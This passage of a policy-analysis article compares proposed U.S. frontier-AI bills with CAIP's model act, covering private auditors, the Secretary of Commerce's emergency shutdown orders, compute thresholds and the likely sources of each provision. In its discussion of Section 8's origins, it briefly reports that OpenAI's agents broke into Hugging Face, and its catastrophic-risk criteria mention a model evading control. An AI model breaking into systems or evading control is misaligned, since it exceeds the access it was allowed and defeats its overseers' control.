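CAIP's 2025 rewrite relied on private auditors, who are also the main enforcement tool in the two House proposals. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier developer as any company that trains a model past the 10^26 threshold. A frontier developer must publish information about each model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. One with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan.

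Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough. The organisation would report at least every six months and have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. These duties cover models that a company uses only internally, which a deployment permit might not cover.

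A critical report from the auditor would not stop a release. The developer would have two weeks to describe its corrections, and the auditor would have another week to comment. If the auditor found an imminent danger of catastrophe, the auditor would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The standard is also more permissive than it sounds, because it accepts risk mitigation if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $10 billion, so a model expected to produce $50 billion in benefits could pass. The model act's deployment rubric instead called for evidence that a system was robustly aligned.

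The drafters tried to address the conflict of interest when a company pays its own auditor. Payment for the yearly audit could not depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. A verification organisation would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. But the developer would still choose the organisation. Victims could sue the organisation only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so it would have much more reason to fear losing its licence than paying damages.

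### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a power that Chilson called dictatorial. It would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a developer from developing, releasing or internally using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the incident involves weapons, certain unsupervised conduct by a model, or a model that evades control.

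A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The government would have to show its evidence and prove its case. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding based on current facts. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

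This design is much more careful than section 16 of the model act, judging by published accounts of that section. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Each order would name a developer and its models, so a single order could not shut down the industry. Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some improvised measures, but an official could still use other laws by giving a different reason, as the Commerce Department might have done with its June 2026 export-control order.

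The Secretary would have more freedom than the model act's Administrator, because the Secretary could issue orders without the President's approval and extend them without Congress's agreement. Congress would only be told within three days. A provisional order, a final order and three renewals could together keep a model off for 405 days. The model act required Congress's agreement to continue a presidential emergency beyond a year.

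Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order expired first, the company might never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the order had been lawful.

### A ratchet in the other direction

Chilson objected that the model act made its rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The FRONTIER Act did the reverse with its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower.

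This protects smaller companies from an official who wants to regulate more of them. It also creates the opposite of the problem Chilson described. If better training methods let a developer produce a dangerous model with 5×10^25 operations, the act would not cover the model, and only Congress could change that. The act directs the Under Secretary to consider efficiency improvements when setting thresholds, which is odd, because such improvements are usually a reason to lower them.

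Hawley and Blumenthal's bill limits officials more strictly. It would let the Energy Department propose a new definition of an advanced system, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. None of the three introduced bills contains anything like the model act's 20% clause for reissuing rules that Congress had rejected.

### Resemblance and influence

Similar powers are weak evidence that legislators copied CAIP. Anyone trying to prevent an AI disaster would probably consider testing, reporting and some way to stop a dangerous model. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licences in 2023, before CAIP published its act.

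Unusual details are better evidence of where a proposal's provisions came from, and most of them match sources other than the model bill. Romney's data-centre definition, which specifies 10^20 operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second, matches President Biden's executive order of October 2023. That order also used 10^26 operations as its main reporting threshold. The Great American AI Act draft has the same $500 million revenue threshold and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as California's SB 53.

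The sponsors' accounts agree with this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names SB 53 and laws from New York and Illinois as those the draft would turn into federal standards. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin credited the House AI Task Force. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found text from several earlier bipartisan bills in the draft. Neither office mentioned CAIP, and no sponsor or staff member of any of the four proposals is known to have credited the model act.

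Section 8 probably has a more recent origin too. Trahan's summary of the June draft lists no emergency power. By the time one appeared in late July, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The best evidence on the other side is Green-Lowe's claim that three offices accepted CAIP's edits. He didn't name the offices because he thought doing so would break Washington's conventions, so outsiders can't check the claim. He said the edited bills had failed in the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025. Only Romney's proposal, of the four discussed here, dates from that Congress.

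Romney's bill does resemble the model act in one small way. The office would judge test results with "standardized rubrics", and CAIP's agency would also use rubrics to score permit applications. The word is unusual in a statute but common among people who design tests. Romney and three colleagues published their framework in the same month that CAIP released its act, so they had probably settled their main ideas independently. CAIP may have improved a few clauses, but there is no sign that its draft was the reference point Green-Lowe had hoped for.

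### How critics received the later bills

Reason attacked the Hawley–Blumenthal bill within days, but its article did not mention CAIP, the 2024 act or effective altruism. It presented the bill as Republicans adopting Democrats' fears about AI and warned that it could make the United States lose its lead. With a bill from two sitting senators to criticise, the magazine had less need to discuss a draft that no legislator had sponsored.

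Reason wrote that developers would need the Energy Department's "approval before deployment", and quoted Ball's description of the bill as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill has no approval step. Ball's phrase is easier to defend, because the bill does not define what taking part in the programme involves or set a deadline for finishing a test. An official could delay a release by continuing to ask for material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also found no formal power to regulate, but called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly turn into active regulation.

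Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the Great American AI Act draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Some of the loudest critics thought it too weak. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a "disastrous proposal", and the Tech Oversight Project called it an "amnesty" for AI companies, Gizmodo reported. Both objected to the clause overriding state laws on AI development. That clause would expire after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's version covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date.

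Chilson correctly expected Congress to consider letting officials block or shut down AI models. But the bill that now contains the shutdown power would also give opponents of SB 1047 much of the federal override of such state laws that they had sought in their own model bill.
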